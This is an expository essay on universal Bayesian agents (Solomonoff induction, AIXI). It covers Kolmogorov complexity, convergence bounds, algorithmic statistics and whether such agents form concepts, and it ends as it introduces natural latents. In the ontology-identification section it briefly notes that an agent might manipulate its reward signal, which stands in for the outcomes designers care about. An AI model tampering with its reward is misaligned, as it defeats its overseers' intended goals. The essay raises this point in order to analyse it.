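# Universal Bayesian agents: whether they form concepts, and whether they can be computed or approximated

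## Universal Bayesian agents and what it would mean for them to have concepts

A universal Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a learner that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what it will observe, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and bases its predictions on all the programs that fit its observations so far. Ray Solomonoff published the predictive half of the idea, now called Solomonoff induction, in 1964. Marcus Hutter added a rule for choosing actions in 2000 and named the complete agent AIXI. Nobody can build either one, but they serve as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes AIXI as the best understood formal account of machine intelligence taken to its extreme.

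Human thinking seems to rely on concepts. Someone who meets an unfamiliar dog groups it with other dogs and expects it to bark, without working out its physics. The definition of a universal Bayesian agent includes programs and weights, but nothing that looks like the concept of a dog. Perhaps the programs contain such concepts. Or perhaps concepts are useful only to creatures that must think quickly with small brains, and an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need them. Deciding between these possibilities first requires knowing what the agent computes.

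### Programs as hypotheses

The basic task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. Given the bits so far, the predictor assigns a probability to each possible next bit. This task covers many kinds of problem, since any data that a computer can store is a string of bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) recasts forecasting the weather, predicting stock prices and classifying objects as questions about how a sequence continues.

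In this setting, a hypothesis is a complete program that either prints the entire sequence or assigns a probability to every way it might continue. For example, a program that reproduces the agent's whole stream of sights and sounds, barking included, is a hypothesis, but the statement "dogs bark" is not.

The predictor starts with a weight on each hypothesis and revises the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the latest observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. A program that simply prints a sequence assigns each observed bit a probability of either one or zero, so a single wrong bit reduces its weight to zero permanently.

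Suppose a predictor has seen the bits 0101010101 and considers only two programs. One is 5 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 8 bits long, alternates for ten bits and then prints only 1s. Both fit the data, so their odds depend only on their starting weights. If a program of length $L$ bits starts with weight $2^{-L}$, the shorter program has weight $1/32$ and the longer one $1/256$, which makes the odds 8 to 1. The predictor therefore gives a probability of 8/9 that the next bit is 0. That bit will rule out one of the programs. If it is 1, only the longer program remains, and the predictor becomes certain that every later bit will be 1.

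The pool can also include random processes. For example, a 3-bit program that copies the random bits after it to the output represents the hypothesis that the sequence is a series of coin tosses. This program is shorter than the other two, so it starts with more weight, but its hypothesis is vague and its weight halves with every bit. It gives any particular run of ten bits a probability of only $1/1024$, so after ten bits its weight is $2^{-3} \times 2^{-10} = 2^{-13}$, which is $1/256$ of the alternating program's weight. Adding it to the pool moves the probability of a 0 from 0.889 to 0.888.

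### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The lengths in that example were made up. To assign real ones, we need a fixed language for programs, and Solomonoff took his from Alan Turing. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape, a head that reads and writes symbols on it, and a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, much as an ordinary computer can run any program loaded into it. Once we fix a universal machine $U$, every computable hypothesis has a length in bits.

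The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is then the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the string of 9s. The shortest program for the random number has to contain all its digits, because a shorter program would have to exploit some regularity, and a random number has none. The conditional complexity $K(x|y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as extra input. If $x$ is a long and complicated passage repeated many times, and $y$ contains one copy of that passage, $K(x|y)$ is small even if $K(x)$ is large.

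All of this depends on $U$. Changing the machine increases a string's complexity by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that lets the new machine run code written for the old one, so the two complexities of any string differ by no more than a constant. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complicated, someone could design a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They regard such machines as unnatural, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Sterkenburg (2026) is more critical in *Solomonoff Induction*, noting that the difference between a given string's complexities on two machines can be arbitrarily large.

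The universal prior puts these pieces together. It gives each string $x$ the combined weight of all the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star stands for whatever the program prints afterwards. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and never erases a bit it has printed. The sum includes a program only up to the point where it has produced $x$, so that no program counts twice. $M(x)$ is also the probability that the output of $U$ starts with $x$ if we feed it an endless series of fair coin tosses instead of a program. A 5-bit program turns up by chance one time in 32, which is why its weight is $2^{-5}$.

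Prediction is division. The probability that a 0 follows $x$ is $M(x0)/M(x)$, the share of the surviving weight that lies on programs whose next bit is 0. (The shares for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print $x$ and then never print anything more.)

Solomonoff induction predicts with a mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of infinitely many hypotheses, and never settles on the simplest one. The shortest program that fits the data has the largest single weight, but every program that fits stays in the average and affects the next prediction. A scientist who holds a theory can point to it, but it is much less clear what one would point to in a mixture.

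### What the convergence bound guarantees

Solomonoff's main result is that this predictor learns any computable pattern, and makes only a limited amount of error on the way. The proof is short. Let $\mu$ be the true source of the sequence, which may be random so long as a program can compute its probabilities, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest such program. The universal prior is a sum of positive terms, and $\mu$ accounts for one of them. So, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine,

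$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A predictor's log loss on a bit is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and 2 bits if it was one quarter. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that, over a sequence of any length, Solomonoff induction's total loss is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits more than that of a predictor that knew $\mu$ from the start. Sterkenburg proves more generally that, for any mixture and on every sequence, the extra loss relative to hypothesis $i$ is at most $-\log w(i)$, where $w(i)$ is the hypothesis's starting weight.

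The two-program example illustrates the bound. With starting weights of 8/9 and 1/9, the predictor's total loss is 0.17 bits if the alternating program is the true one and 3.17 bits if the program that switches to 1s is. In both cases the whole loss occurs on the eleventh bit, where the two programs first disagree.

Averaging over the sequences that $\mu$ might generate, and turning log loss into squared error, gives the bound in its usual form:

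$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$. The left side adds up, over all time, the squared gap between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true one. Because this sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences that has probability zero. If the shortest description of the source takes 1,000 bits, the sum is at most about 347, ignoring the constant, so the expected number of steps at which the prediction is off by more than a tenth is below 35,000, even over an infinite sequence. If the source has no randomness and a program of $L$ bits generates the sequence, the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most $L$ times.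 Each such step at least halves the probability the predictor assigns to the sequence so far, and that probability never falls below $2^{-L}$.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A program that alternates for a million bits and then prints 1s is only about twenty bits longer than one that alternates forever, because a million takes about twenty bits to write down. The predictor can still be wrong at the switch, however many earlier bits it predicted correctly. The bound also assumes that the source is computable, which Sterkenburg calls an inductive assumption like any other, though a very broad one.

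He also argues that the result offers less support than enthusiasts often think for Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. The proof needs only that the mixture gives every hypothesis some positive weight. Simplicity determines how large the constant is for a given source, but a mixture with different positive weights would also converge. This seems right about convergence, though the difference between a constant of 100 bits and one of a billion bits matters greatly to a learner with a finite life.

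The bound applies only to predictions and places no condition on how a predictor arrives at them. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this, writing that from a purely utilitarian standpoint only predictions matter, not models.

### From prediction to action: AIXI

AIXI uses the same mixture to choose what to do. Time runs in cycles up to a fixed lifetime $m$. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

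$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the learning part, which is the universal prior with actions added. Each $q$ is a program for an environment that takes in the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, reproduce everything it has received so far and then produce the particular future under consideration. Each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when they fail to match the growing history.

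Everything to the left is planning. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The sums over $o$ and $r$ average over what the environment might return, since the agent does not control that, and each "max" picks the best action at its point. The sums and maximizations alternate through all the remaining cycles because the agent takes each action after receiving the results of the earlier ones. Game-playing programs search their trees of moves in a similar way. The "arg max" at the far left returns the first action of the best plan.

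AIXI's choice of action depends on the possible rewards as well as on its predictions. In the example of the ten alternating bits, suppose the agent has one cycle left and must bet on the next bit. A correct bet on 0 earns a reward of 1, and a correct bet on 1 earns 10. The learning part gives 0 a probability of 8/9, so betting on 0 earns 8/9 on average and betting on 1 earns 10/9. AIXI therefore bets on 1, even though it considers 0 more likely. If the rewards were equal, it would bet on 0 with the same beliefs. AIXI also needs no separate rule for exploration. Genewein and colleagues explain that an action that reveals which environment the agent is in scores well whenever the information would raise later rewards, and that the agent stops exploring once it would not.

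AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In a particular environment, another agent may do better. The theory is also less complete for AIXI than for pure prediction. Hutter reported in 2012 that researchers had proved only weak and limited results about how well AIXI predicts when it is rewarded for correct predictions.

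AIXI stores its entire history, so it never has to summarise its past to save memory, which is directly relevant to whether it forms concepts.

### What counts as a concept

Philosophers and psychologists agree on roughly what concepts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), they are the building blocks of thoughts, and people rely on them to categorise, draw inferences, remember, learn and decide. In the entry's example, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. All three thoughts use the same concept, TALLER, and she could also apply it to people she has not yet met. A person can build an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of concepts, which philosophers call the productivity of thought.

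Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. On the dominant view in cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language. On a rival view, a concept is an ability, so having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some conclusions about them. On a third view, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express, and they exist whether or not anybody grasps them. The third view is of little help here, because we can't learn what is inside a particular thinker from meanings that exist independently of all thinkers.

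On the ability view, Solomonoff induction can acquire every computable concept. Rathmanner and Hutter define learning a concept $C$ as learning a function that returns 1 for the items in $C$ and 0 for all others. They turn this into sequence prediction by listing items, each followed by its label, and ending with an item that has no label yet. Predicting the next symbol then classifies that item. If some program generates the items and labels together, the convergence bound covers the labels, so a universal predictor comes to sort cats from non-cats about as well as any computable rule could.

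But nothing in that procedure writes the function down. An observer recovers it by presenting items and recording the answers, and could do the same with any sufficiently good predictor, whatever goes on inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It may make perfect sense to describe a chess computer as thinking that it should bring its queen out early, even though its code contains no representation with that content. The observer supplies this description, which is useful for predicting the computer's moves.

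The definition of a concept has to distinguish these two cases. Here, a concept is a part of a representation that the agent can store, recognise and reuse separately in many predictions. It is discrete if one could change or remove it without changing the other parts. This definition follows the representational view, and defenders of the ability view may object that it excludes perfectly good concepts. The choice is practical, because if good prediction were enough, every good predictor would have concepts by definition and there would be nothing left to investigate.

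Two programs can make the same correct forecasts even if only one of them has the concept of a storm. Two imaginary programs both predict rain, wind and wave height from air pressure readings, and both are always right. The first uses three enormous tables that list the correct forecast for every possible series of readings. The second computes a single quantity from the readings, which its programmers labelled "storm", and derives all three forecasts from it. An observer can find storms in the output of either program, but only the second has the concept, because one stored quantity feeds many predictions and changing it alters all three forecasts together. To get the same effect in the first program, its author would have to revise the tables entry by entry.

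This test is harder to apply to a mixture of all programs. Some programs in the mixture will resemble the tables, and some will contain something like the storm variable. Hutter observes that AIXI's models of the world are short programs and that "any ontology is implicit in these programs" (an ontology is a list of the kinds of things the world contains). "Implicit" could mean either that the concepts are present but unlabelled or that an observer supplies them when interpreting the programs.

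### Uncomputable and intractable

People often describe these agents as impossible to run, which can mean either uncomputable or intractable. A quantity is uncomputable if no program can produce it, however much time and memory the program has. A calculation is intractable if a program for it exists and would finish, but needs more time or memory than any real machine could have. Calculations are usually classed as tractable if the time and memory they need grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube.

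Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. Finding $M(0101010101)$ would require knowing every program whose output begins with those ten bits. One can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that print the string, and the total will rise towards the right answer. But at any moment some programs have printed only 010101 and are still running, and they may or may not print the rest. No general method can tell which will, for the same reason that none can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem). So one can never know how much weight is still missing. AIXI inherits this problem. Hutter describes it as only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, but there is no way to tell when they have reached it.

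Planning in AIXI would be intractable even if somebody supplied the correct weights. An agent with two possible actions and two possible responses in each cycle has $4^{20}$ futures to compare over twenty cycles, which is about a trillion. Over a hundred cycles, the number has sixty-one digits. A finite computer could in principle work through all of these futures, but none ever will.

Hutter's AIXItl, a version of the agent with limits on program length and running time, is computable but, by his own account, still intractable. According to the online reference work Arbital, it needs "an impossibly large finite computer instead of a hypercomputer", a hypercomputer being a hypothetical machine that can do what no Turing machine can. Genewein and colleagues list incomputability and intractability separately among the limits on any superintelligence, and add that intractability often describes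 the worst case. Approximate methods frequently do well on the problems that arise in practice, with far less computation than the worst case requires.

That leaves room for concepts to be useful. A program that uses a storm variable in place of three giant tables needs less memory and has fewer separate things to learn. An agent with unlimited resources gains nothing from such savings. Does the ideal agent have concepts, or do observers only find them in its predictions? How much computation does it need once its uncomputable parts are replaced with finite ones? If concepts are a response to that computational burden, could a fast approximation manage without them by saving effort in some other way? Genewein and colleagues report the view of the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information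 at a time, and that machines with faster channels may not need abstractions of that kind. His argument concerns the speed of communication, but a machine with very fast channels could still be far too slow to compare all the programs that fit the information it receives.

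## How a mixture of all programs represents the world

After any sequence of observations, Solomonoff induction yields an infinite list of programs, each with a weight. New observations change the weights but never the programs, and the calculation uses nothing about a program except its length and output.

If a predictor of this kind has the concept of a ball, the concept could be part of one program, a piece of code that many programs share, or a pattern in the predictions.

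### Where a concept could be

The list starts with every program, so some programs on it contain a variable for a ball's position. The list also includes variables for every other concept anyone has used, and for endless others nobody would want. But the rule for assigning weights doesn't refer to variables, so it doesn't directly give a program more weight for containing a useful one.

Shared code looks more promising. Suppose a thousand surviving programs all contain the same 200-bit routine for moving a ball through the air. A human programmer would store the routine once and let all thousand programs call it. The universal prior has no such library. It adds up $2^{-\ell(p)}$ for each whole program $p$, and changing the routine in one of them would leave the other 999 as they were. One kind of sharing does appear in the algebra. If many programs begin with the same string $r$ and continue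 with different strings $s$, the opening factors out of their combined weight:

$$\sum_s 2^{-\ell(rs)} = 2^{-\ell(r)} \sum_s 2^{-\ell(s)}$$

The opening then works like a shared assumption, and its total weight rises when the programs that begin with it predict well. But the sum factors equally well by any opening, including a meaningless one such as 0110, and code in the middle of a program does not factor out. An analyst can group the programs by their openings, but the predictor's calculation does not need the grouping.

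That leaves the predictions. If a ball rolls behind a wall, a well-trained mixture will predict that it comes out on the other side. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) discusses a criterion, which the philosopher David Wallace credits to Dennett, that a pattern is real if including it makes theories more useful, more explanatory or more reliable in their predictions. Temperature meets this criterion, although it is not a basic quantity in particle physics. Balls meet it too, so an observer can justifiably describe the mixture's predictions in terms of balls. But as with Dennett's chess computer, that description would fit any predictor with the same outputs, whatever is stored inside.

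### Programs that no observation can separate

Imagine two programs that output exactly the same observations forever. One simulates particles and has no variable for a ball. The other has such a variable and computes what the agent sees from it. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number at every step, so the odds between program $p$ and program $q$ never move from where they started:

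$$\frac{w(p)}{w(q)} = 2^{\,\ell(q)-\ell(p)}$$

If the particle program is 900 bits long and the ball program is 920, the odds are $2^{20}$, or about a million to one, in favour of the particles. These odds stay the same however many observations are made. If the ball program were instead 20 bits shorter than the particle program, the same odds would favour the balls.

Which program is shorter depends on how simply the starting positions can be described. A simulation that has to list the starting position of every particle in a ball will be enormously long, and a program that stores a few numbers for the whole ball will be much shorter. But if a short rule generates all the starting positions, the simulation may already be as short as it can be, and adding a variable for the ball would only make it longer.

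Deleting one of the two programs and giving its weight to the other would leave every prediction unchanged. A list of possible outputs, each with its total weight, could even replace the whole mixture and give the same predictions. The same holds for AIXI if two environment programs return the same observations and rewards whatever the agent does, because AIXI's planning formula uses nothing else about them.

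### A coin with and without a bias

A coin gives a case small enough to work out in full. Let $\theta$ be the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, and suppose that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' rule weights each value by $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$. The probability that the next toss is heads is the average of $\theta$ under those weights:

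$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or two thirds.

One program could make these predictions by storing a probability curve over all possible biases, updating it after each toss and taking its average. This program represents the bias, and it could also use the curve to work out, for example, the chance that the bias is above 0.9. Another program counts heads and tosses, then divides the number of heads plus one by the number of tosses plus two, which gives the same predictions without storing a curve or representing the bias.

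A third program imitates an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". It draws a ball at random, reports the mark, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind. After $h$ heads in $n$ draws, $h+1$ of the $n+2$ balls are marked "heads", so it makes the same predictions as the other two. Yet nothing in this program corresponds to a fixed property of a coin, since the contents of the urn change with every draw.

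These programs make the same prediction for every toss. In most programming languages the one with the two counts would probably be the shortest, so a universal prior would favour the version that leaves out the bias. Someone could argue that the concept is still there because the counts contain all the information needed to rebuild the curve, but the program never rebuilds it.

A mixture of many simple programs, each with a fixed bias such as 0.70 or 0.71, can also produce the same predictions. A fine enough grid of biases matches the formula as closely as one likes. Uncertainty about the bias exists only in how the weight is spread across these programs, and no single program represents it.

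### Splitting a string into structure and noise

So far we have treated each program as a whole, without examining its contents. In the 1970s, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to divide those contents into parts, which later researchers developed into a field called algorithmic statistics. Its basic tool is the two-part code, which describes a string by giving a model of its regularities, followed by the details the model leaves open. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi uses the example of a record of planetary observations. The first part contains the laws of gravity and the parameters of the particular system, and the second part contains the measurement errors.

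In Kolmogorov's version, a model of the string $x$ is a finite set $S$ that contains $x$. Describing the set takes $K(S)$ bits, and picking out $x$ from its members takes about $\log_2 |S|$ bits more, where $|S|$ is the number of members. The Kolmogorov structure function gives the smallest possible second part for each limit $\alpha$ on the first:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_{S \ni x}\{\log_2 |S| : K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

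*Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) gives a simple example, to which we add numbers here. Let $x$ be 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros. The simplest model is the set of all 2,000-bit strings, and picking out $x$ from that set takes 2,000 bits. A slightly longer model, the set of 2,000-bit strings whose second half is all zeros, cuts this to 1,000 bits. Adding more detail to the model doesn't shorten the total description any further. For example, including the first ten random bits makes the model ten bits longer, and picking out $x$ then takes ten fewer bits.

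The best total is therefore a little over 1,000 bits, and the simplest model that achieves it is the one that specifies the zeros. This minimal sufficient model contains all the regularity in the string and none of the noise. The length of the model's description is called the string's sophistication, a term introduced by Moshe Koppel, who defined it using programs that always halt rather than sets. A long run of coin tosses has very high complexity but a sophistication of about zero. Vitányi also proves that some strings contain no noise at all, so the simplest explanation of such a string is the string itself.

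A good reason to trust short two-part codes is the proof in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that, at every limit on the model's complexity, the shortest two-part code gives the best explanation among the models allowed. This holds for every individual string, not just with high probability.

However, the theory does not define what counts as a part of this structure. It only measures how many bits of structure a string has. In the planetary example, the first part of the code combines the law of gravity, the masses and the starting positions in one string, without marking where the law ends or which bits concern Jupiter. Applying the same method to that string would not separate them, because the string is already a shortest description. It is therefore incompressible, like a run of coin tosses, and the method would classify all of it as noise.

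Bédard and Bergeron describe a way to get more than one level from the structure function. Each extra bit in the model can always remove at least one bit from the second part, but sometimes a few extra bits remove far more, as the zeros did above. They call this a drop, and propose that several drops in one string's structure function are the mark of emergence, where a large system has new properties that its components lack. The idea is attractive for describing levels, such as a gas and its molecules, but each model still describes the whole string, only in more detail than the last. Concepts would be more like parts of a model, as streets are parts of a city map.

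Epstein (2024) raises a more basic problem in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, arguing that the unrestricted structure function finds almost no structure in any string from the physical world. The minimal sufficient model of $x$ needs only about as many bits as it takes to write down the number $K(x)$, plus the information that a solution to the halting problem would give about $x$. Epstein takes the second quantity to be negligible for physical data, based on a postulate by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. A string with a complexity of a million bits would then have a model of perhaps a few dozen bits. That is too small to hold the masses and starting positions of the planets, and probably too small for the law of gravity, so they would all end up in the part of the description meant for noise.

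Vereshchagin and Shen illustrate the same problem with an old, scratched recording. Ideally, the best model would capture the music and leave the scratches to the second part of the description. But a search through all short programs produces an ordered list of strings, and a suitable block of that list is an equally good model of the recording by every measure in the theory. The information in such a block is essentially the number of strings that have short descriptions. It has nothing to do with music, and two different recordings could have the same "structure", which they write "looks like a failure".

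To fix this, they propose accepting a model only if a short program that halts on every input can compute it from the data. They show that these "strong" models are essentially the ones that belong to a simple partition, a rule that sorts all strings into non-overlapping classes. Such a partition is much closer to a concept, because its rule also applies to unseen strings. However, some strings, which they call "strange", have good models but no good strong ones, and a strong model still places the whole string in one class.

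To get separate parts, one has to choose a format that provides for them. The minimum message length principle, an early relative of the two-part code, does this for a collection of measured objects. It records the class of each object, the average properties of each class, and how far each object departs from its class average. The best classification is the one that makes this record shortest. Applied to the lengths and weights of a thousand fish from two species, the method would store each species' averages once and use them for every fish of that species. Those averages meet the definition of a concept, since one can store, recognise and reuse them separately, but they are there because the format includes classes. Epstein concludes more generally that separating a model from noise requires substantial limits on which models and encodings are allowed, whereas Solomonoff induction admits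 every program. Condensation, a later theory about organising information into latents, also starts by imposing a format.

### Whether the shortest program would read like a theory

Many people who work on this subject expect, with good reason, that the heaviest program in the mixture will resemble a scientific theory. Bédard and Bergeron quote Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, who defines a scientific theory as a computer program that lets you compute or explain your experimental data. A shortest program has no avoidable repetition, so one that predicts the movements of a hundred moons will contain a single law of motion and apply it a hundred times. Such reuse is part of what makes something a concept.

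But such a program might be impossible to read. Vitányi notes that a shortest program contains no redundancy, whereas textbooks are full of it. A shortest program will also merge any two routines that have the same form, whatever they are about. For example, force equals mass times acceleration and electrical power equals current times voltage, so the program would use the same multiplication routine for both. A human programmer gives the variables names, but these don't affect what the program does and are missing from the code the machine runs. Some of the shortest programs also take an astronomically long time to finish, and a person would not recognise their intermediate steps as reasoning about moons.

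Even a perfectly readable theory might lack the concepts we are looking for. Wallace remarks that nobody could define a haircut within the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the elementary particles. If the shortest program for an agent's observations consists of the laws of physics, a starting state and some way of locating the agent, it would be a scientific theory, but dogs and haircuts could still be missing from it. The physicist Philip Anderson, whom Bédard and Bergeron also quote, argued that each level of complexity in nature needs new concepts and laws, and that knowing the fundamental laws does not let anyone reconstruct the rest. However, Anderson was writing about human scientists. An agent with unlimited computing power could simulate the particles and read off the result, so it would have no practical need for the higher levels.

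So the comparison with science is reasonable for general laws, which are used so widely that including them makes a program shorter overall. It is much weaker for everyday concepts. We can also infer little from it about the rest of the mixture, which contains infinitely many longer programs, some only slightly longer, that may be organised quite differently.

### How the choice of machine decides what is short

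The length of a program depends on which universal machine runs it. The choice of machine affects predictions less and less as data accumulate, because the total extra loss from choosing the worse machine is at most about the length of an interpreter for the other machine's programs.

The choice of machine permanently affects representation. In the earlier example, the particle program has 900 bits and the ball program has 920. If 200 of the ball program's bits are the routine for moving a ball, a machine with that routine built in as a 5-bit instruction shortens the program to 725 bits. If the particle program stays at 900, the odds go from a million to one in favour of particles to $2^{175}$ to one in favour of balls. No observation can correct this, because the two programs predict the same things. Complexities on different machines are guaranteed to differ by a limited amount, but this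 doesn't settle which program is favoured, because the limit is at least as large as the difference in length between the two programs.

Real programming languages differ in this way. A world of things with properties takes less code to describe in an object-oriented language, and a world of processes takes less in a procedural one. Someone who wanted a universal agent with human-like concepts could choose a machine on which those concepts have short descriptions. The agent would then have the concepts because its designer supplied them, and a different designer could supply others without making its long-run predictions any worse.

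### Good design hidden inside the hypotheses

If the formula says nothing about the insides of programs, it may also have nothing to say about what makes a predictor good. This objection came up in the discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 essay about agents that are smaller than the world they live in. The objector was the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who reposted the comment as *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*

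Theories of ideal rationality typically take a set $S$ of strategies that somebody could actually run and define a rule $R$ that either compares them all and follows the best, or averages them according to how well they have performed. The rule does at least as well as the best strategy in $S$ because it has access to all of them, but it is usually too demanding to belong to $S$. In Solomonoff induction, $S$ contains the computable predictors and $R$ is uncomputable, so any agent that someone builds is a single member of $S$. If averaging over models is a good idea, some program in $S$ already does it in each of the ways that are computable, and the ideal theory describes only the additional benefit of doing it uncomputably. nostalgebraist therefore objects to calling a good predictor an approximation of the ideal. A strong chess player's moves may resemble those recommended by a rule that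 polls every possible player and gives more weight to those with better records, but the player does not choose moves by polling other players.

One commenter replied that this was like saying we need aeroplanes and not fluid dynamics. A general theory can guide practice if engineers start from the ideal and add assumptions until the problem becomes manageable. The commenter's example was a depth camera that has to work out its own movement. The ideal calculation is very hard, but it takes little computation if one assumes that successive images differ mainly by a simple geometric transformation. When the system goes wrong, engineers can look for the fault among the assumptions they added.

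Another commenter pointed to chess programs. Searching every line of play is optimal but far too slow, while searching a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a rule of thumb works well. nostalgebraist answered that an ideal usually has many approximations, and knowing the ideal doesn't explain why some are good and others bad. For example, several infinite series add up to pi. After ten terms, one gives 3.04, while another matches pi to seven decimal places. Both results come from cutting off an infinite series, so that can't explain why the second is accurate.

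This answer seems right, and the chess example supports it more than its author intended. Much of a chess program's skill is in the rule that scores positions, which may include ideas such as king safety. The definition of perfect play specifies what the score should estimate, but it doesn't include king safety, so programmers had to find that idea elsewhere. The camera's geometric assumption also came from knowledge of cameras. Solomonoff induction similarly sets a standard for predictions. If good predictors use concepts because concepts help, that fact is hidden inside the programs, and the standard doesn't indicate it.

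### Finding a given thing inside an arbitrary program

Not knowing what the programs contain may not matter for prediction, but it matters a great deal when giving an agent a goal about something in the world, because the goal has to refer to whatever the agent uses to represent that thing. This is called the ontology identification problem.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal is defined by its inputs, including the reward signal, and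 these stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about changes in the world, and the reward is only a stand-in for those changes that the agent might find ways to manipulate.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, with probabilities for moving between them and for what the agent sees in each. A computer searches for two mappings, one in each direction, that make each model simulate the other as closely as possible. The search does not use the labels on the states.

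In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can detect when it is at either end but can't tell the middle positions apart. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal assigned a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other position, as intended.

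The ends were easy to map because the agent can see them, but the result would have been less clear for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same mapping would give the fourth of the five positions a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about one half. The agent can't tell from its experience whether its designers meant this. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also needs a complete table of states for both models, which an arbitrary program does not supply.

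The reference work Arbital poses a harder version of the problem, in which the agent should make as much diamond as possible and may use unlimited computing power. A diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. Some programs in the mixture might list carbon atoms, some might track only protons, neutrons and electrons, and some might compute field values at points in space. The agent would need a procedure that takes any such program and returns the amount of diamond in the world it describes. Such a procedure can fail, as in the coin example, where a search for a variable representing the bias will find none in the program that only keeps counts. A general solution would be easier if all good predictors had to share certain variables, and the theory of natural latents is an attempt to find such variables.

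Even with a perfect procedure for recognising diamond, an agent could not tell apart programs that produce the same observations. Suppose that in one program, pressing a button creates a diamond in a sealed vault that the agent will never open, while in another the button does nothing. If the agent would see the same things either way, its experience can never change the relative odds of the two programs. An ordinary AIXI would have no reason to care, because its rewards would also be the same. But an agent that wants diamonds would have to decide whether to press the button, and its decision would depend on which program is shorter on the machine its designers chose.

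## When two ideal predictors must find the same categories

Programs that describe the world very differently can make exactly the same predictions, yet people rarely struggle to agree on what they are talking about. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. That is far too few to single out one meaning among all the possible ones, so babies must have narrowed the candidates before hearing the word. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to find conditions under which two minds must arrive at matching candidates.

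The paper illustrates the problem with two Solomonoff inductors, agents that predict by Solomonoff induction. One is a customer in a foreign bar and the other is the bartender. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink on another table and asks for one. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, the customer says yes, and the drink that arrives is the one the customer expected.

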